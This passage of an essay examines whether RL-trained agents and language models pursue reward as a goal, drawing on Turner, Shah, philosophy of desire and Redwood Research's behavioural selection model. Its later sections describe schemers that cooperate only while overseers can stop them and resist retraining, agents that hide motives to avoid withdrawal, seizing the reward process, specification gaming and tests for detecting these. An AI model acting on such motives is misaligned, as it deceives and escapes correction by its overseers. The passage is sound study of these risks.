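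Turner's test is also hard to apply to that case, because it requires a task that we can specify apart from reward, and a new lever machine has no equivalent of the pizza. The only task is to satisfy the machine's reward function, so "the task without reward" has to mean satisfying the rule while the counter shows 0, which is the same as the test with crossed wires.

By 2025, Turner had given up one of the original arguments, which was that a network has no concept of reward early in training and so cannot start to pursue it. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. They also learn the stereotype of a clever AI that always pursues reward, and may act it out. Turner now thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it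 to.

Turner still holds that reward isn't by definition a trained agent's goal and that realistic reward functions don't represent goals, and still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. On this view, most of what people call reward hacking is *specification gaming*, in which a model gets a high score in a way nobody intended, such as by writing the expected answers into its code. The prediction would fail if a model, without instructions or demonstrations to do so, chose the reward signal over the task more than 70% of the time across varied settings by interfering with the signal itself. Models rarely rewrote their reward code in Denison and colleagues' experiment, which supports Turner so far, though most agents have had few clear opportunities to choose between the signal and the task.

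Turner also warns against taking a model's stated reasons at face value. "To get higher reward, I should do X" may be loose wording for doing well, or an imitation of how AI systems talk in the training text. It may also mean that the model values reward, either as a step towards some other aim or for its own sake. The same doubt applies to the transcript in which an o3 checkpoint worked out how a grader would mark its unfinished code.

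### The case for a mere summary

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thinks people read too much into networks that adapt with frozen weights. It is elementary reinforcement learning theory that when an agent can't observe everything that matters, its best policy depends on what it has seen so far. For example, the best policy for a lever machine has to keep track of past rewards. Reinforcement learning tends to find near-optimal policies for such problems. Anyone who accepted both points should have expected Wang and colleagues' results, and shouldn't treat those results as evidence of a new kind of goal. Shah is willing to say that the network has learned a learning algorithm, but we can't tell from good performance whether it searches among its options or has memorised what good behaviour looks like.

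Shah's other point concerns *coherence arguments*, according to which an agent should maximise the average of some utility function, because otherwise another strategy would never do worse than its own and would sometimes do better. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah denies that maximising this average gives an agent a goal in the ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs the reasoning as follows: all behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function isn't enough. The degenerate pairs of planner and reward function that Armstrong and Mindermann constructed make the first premise easy to grant. Proving that a network is Bayes-optimal would therefore not prove that it has a terminal goal.

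The *Comment* accepts the argument but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also defends a link, but as a pressure rather than a guarantee. An agent with conflicting preferences loses by its own standards, which gives it a reason to make them consistent. The outer training algorithm puts a similar pressure on a lever network by penalising wasted pulls, which pushes the network to pursue payouts consistently on the training machines. If training never included a crossed counter, the algorithm puts no pressure on what the network does with one.

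### What having a goal amounts to

Shah's argument doesn't specify what would make behaviour goal-directed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal if treating it as an agent with that goal reliably predicts its behaviour across a wide range of circumstances. This undercuts the summary reading, because if "maximises expected return under a posterior" is an accurate summary in this sense, then on this view the agent has that goal. Views of this kind are called *interpretationism*. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that such views allow very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires. They don't require consciousness or a particular internal mechanism.

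Someone who supposes that the network wants payouts can predict, without seeing its weights, that it will mostly settle on the better lever of a new machine. The supposition is less useful for the agent that keeps a tally, because the rule "add one when left pays or right fails" is just as short and predicts the same pulls.

While the counter works, an interpretationist still has no basis for choosing between the signal reading and the latent-function reading. The network's behaviour when the counter is crossed or covered could favour one of them. But if that behaviour is erratic, the interpretationist has no further evidence, and should probably conclude that the network had a goal in ordinary conditions with no definite content beyond them.

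Other theories define desire by what produces the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls the action-based theory the most widely held. In its simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This implies that people who stutter desire to stutter, and that the lever network without memory desires to pull left. A better version requires a disposition to take whatever actions one *believes* will bring it about. The recurrent network meets this requirement if its record of payouts counts as a belief about the levers, and Mikulik and colleagues' evidence suggests that it might. The better version also makes the content of the desire testable, for example with the button.

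According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive *reward-based learning*, an unconscious process he identifies with the brain's dopamine system. On this view, action and pleasure are common effects of desire but not part of what it is, so a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires if it could represent things and learn in the right way.

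A Bayes-adaptive agent contains two processes that might qualify. The outer loop is clearly reward-based learning, but the designer's simulator computes the reward, so no representation inside the network drives the learning, which also stops when the designer freezes the weights. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, similarly notes that when simple networks are trained in the ordinary way, the reward arrives after the network has processed its input and makes no difference to that processing. Butlin is asking whether AI systems could have experiences that feel good or bad, but whether the network has access to the reward matters for desires too. The inner loop is a stronger candidate because, as Butlin notes, a network that learns from a record of past rewards can link them to its earlier actions and then act differently.

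It is less clear that the inner loop is the right kind of learning. In reward-based learning, better results than expected strengthen the tendency that led to them, and worse results weaken it. On the three-lever machine, the agent learns as much from a 0 on the left lever as it would from a 1, and the 0 makes it certain about a lever it has never tried. This looks more like revising a belief. Another difficulty is that when the counter is covered and a green lamp guides the agent's learning, Schroeder's condition seems to imply that the agent desires green light, even if it treats the light only as a sign. An ideal Bayes-adaptive agent meets the condition loosely at best. A cruder network, in which payouts raise or lower a preference for each lever, might meet it better.

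Even a network that met the condition might have something more like a drive than a desire. In an abstract on PhilPeople, Butlin argues that a good theory should sharply separate desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, and counts this as an advantage over Schroeder's theory. A response to the counter that stays the same in every task is more like hunger than like wanting a particular meal.

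Being an agent requires less than having a terminal goal. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents because their training is sensitive to what their outputs are good for. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* adds that systems that use a model to search ahead may be able to act for reasons. Shah says we cannot tell from a meta-trained network's performance whether it searches ahead.

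de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the latent-function reading a basis in psychology. People learn from simple reward signals, such as the taste of sugar, but they don't seem to treat the signals as the point of living. Most regard pressing a button to maximise them as pathological. Nor can reward simply be whatever people have come to want for its own sake, because they had to learn those wants, and that learning needed a target too.

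The proposal is that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, *basic value*, in the way that light on the retina is evidence about distance. If $\theta$ is the unknown parameter that fixes basic value and $b_t(\theta)$ is the posterior after history $h_t$, the agent estimates the value of a state as

$$\hat V_t(s) = \mathbb{E}_{b_t(\theta)}\left[V_\theta(s)\right]$$

where $V_\theta(s)$ is the long-run basic value to be had from $s$ if $\theta$ is the truth. A manufactured reward is then like an optical illusion, which the agent can discount once it knows the source. The estimate approaches the true value only if the agent's model is sound and its evidence isn't systematically misleading. If healthy eating is what has basic value and sweetness is the signal, a simple learner never gets there.

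On this view, nothing the agent learns to want is terminal in the usual sense, because every motive is an estimate of the same hidden quantity. That quantity needn't exist. De Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness, and argues that we could fully explain his psychology even if nothing were holy. An agent could likewise pursue "the true reward function" on a machine for which nobody had defined one. But the theory is about natural agents. A network could have the design it describes, but the theory gives no reason to think that meta-training favours this design over one that pursues the reward signal.

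### Motives that fit the same training

An agent that pursues reward might want it for its own sake or as a means to something else. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research approach this question with a *behavioural selection* model. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* applies the model to a wider family of motives than reward-seeking.

In the model, an agent's actions affect, for example, whether its code passes tests, and the test results affect its reward. The reward affects which patterns training strengthens in the network, and so which patterns influence the system that people later use. That influence has further consequences in the world. A motive survives training if acting on it tends to preserve it, and motives aimed at different links in this causal chain can all meet this condition.

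*Reward-seekers* aim at reward itself. They belong to a larger group, *fitness-seekers*, which aim at surviving selection or at a close cause of it. *Schemers* aim at something like long-term power, and collect reward in training because otherwise training would change them. A *kludge* is a bundle of narrower motives and habits, such as making tests pass and flattering the user, that together produce the rewarded behaviour. All of them can earn the maximum reward. "Get whatever this environment rewards" is a terminal goal for a reward-seeker and an instrumental one for a schemer, but for a kludge it only summarizes the behaviour that its narrower motives and habits produce.

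Scores can't distinguish a schemer from a reward-seeker, so the outcome depends on which patterns are easiest for training to build and keep. A schemer has to work out why reward serves its goal. That reasoning never changes what it does in training, so it may disappear and leave an agent that seeks reward for its own sake. But a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming, and only a few goals count as reward-seeking.

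Habits are quick to compute but fail in new tasks that none of them fit, so varied training favours more general motives. Meta-training on lever machines should therefore eliminate a habit of pulling the left lever, but it would not eliminate a habit of staying with a lever after it pays out and switching after several failures.

| Motive | How far ahead it looks | Attitude to overseers | Given control of its reward |
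|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for its own sake | To the end of the episode (all the actions that share one reward) | Wants good marks, and doesn't care what they do to it later | Sets it to the maximum, even if this gives it away |
| Influence: being the system people use | Through the period of use | Hides anything that would get it withdrawn | Gives up reward that would expose it |
| Reward as a means to long-term power | Years or decades | Cooperates while they can stop it | Uses control only if that serves its long-term goal, and resists retraining that would replace the goal |
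| Bundle of habits | No single horizon | Whatever responses training left | Tampers only if some habit leads there |

These are idealised types, and Redwood Research expects real systems to mix them. How the agent in the first row behaves depends heavily on what it counts as an episode. If one reward covers a single short task, the agent has little time to do anything drastic, but if it believes that months of work share one reward, its best plan could be to take control of the reward process by force. An agent that cares only about its own episode also makes a fairly good monitor of its copies, because it gains nothing from their success and may earn reward by reporting them.

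It is uncertain what a reward-seeker does when nobody is offering reward. It may act on the possibility that it is still in training, however unlikely that seems. This weakens the test with the covered counter, because an agent that keeps pulling the best lever may care about the rule or may suspect that someone is still counting reward.

Developers can look for reward-seekers with an *honest test*, in which they truthfully offer the agent control of its own weights and training inside an isolated system and watch what it does. In theory, a reward-seeker sets its reward to the maximum even though it knows the developers may then decide not to use the agent, while an influence-seeker or a schemer keeps hiding its motives. But the agent may not believe the offer. If developers train against a positive result, they may teach the agent to distrust such tests, or may replace a reward-seeker with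 an influence-seeker.

On the three-lever machine, an honest test would offer the agent the button and warn it that engineers scrap any agent that presses it. With three pulls left at even odds, a reward-seeker still presses the button. An influence-seeker explores instead, as does an agent that sincerely wants to satisfy the machine's rule. The test can expose an agent that fits the signal reading, but it can't distinguish the sincere agent that designers most want from the influence-seekers they fear.

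Training can also change an agent's beliefs without changing its motive. Redwood Research describes an assistant that still wants to do what users intend, but now believes users want whatever earns reward. In training, it acts like a reward-seeker. Convincing it that a user wants something else might change its behaviour, but would not change the behaviour of an agent that cares only about the reward.

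Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" to model how an agent's inputs lead to its actions, and don't claim that a matching part exists inside the network. Someone who holds the summary reading can accept the whole model. The rows of the table would still lead to different predictions, and those predictions are what matters for many safety decisions.

### What a judge could check

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines whether language models have beliefs and desires by looking at their internal representations and dispositions to act. Both considerations apply to Bayes-adaptive agents. Anyone judging an agent this way also needs to know how stable the results are across contexts.

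To test the agent's dispositions, the judge has to separate things that normally go together. Crossing the wires separates the signal from the rule. The engineer's offer to rewire the machine separates a standing desire for whatever produces reward from a desire for a particular lever. To find out whether reward is a terminal goal, the judge has to remove anything else that reward might help the agent get. For example, the judge could convince the agent that this is its last task and that nobody will use its score to train it or decide its future. If the agent then stops seeking reward, it was probably seeking reward as a means. If it continues, reward may be its terminal goal, but it may also be acting from habit or doubting what it was told.

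Evidence from inside the network helps with those last possibilities. The judge would look for a quantity that tracks expected reward and check that altering it alters the agent's choices. Decoding the quantity isn't enough, given how much Mikulik and colleagues could recover from untrained networks. Watching the quantity on a machine that the agent knows has crossed wires would be more informative. The signal reading gains support if the quantity follows the counter and the agent's choices follow the quantity, while the latent-function reading gains support if the quantity follows the rule. Someone who accepts Schroeder's theory would need this evidence to give a verdict, but an interpretationist would not.

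An attribution such as "wants high reward" is stable if it keeps predicting what the agent does with unfamiliar levers, in mazes and in code, and over both short and long tasks. It should also remain true after the agent reasons about its own aims. Redwood Research doubts that reward-seeking would survive such reasoning, because short-sighted goals give an agent little reason to preserve them, and because "reward" has no clear meaning in many of the situations a powerful system might face. If the judge has to add an exception for each new setting, a list of habits is the better description. If an agent passes every check on lever machines but fails elsewhere, the judge can say that it pursues reward on lever machines but has no basis for predicting what it will do outside them.
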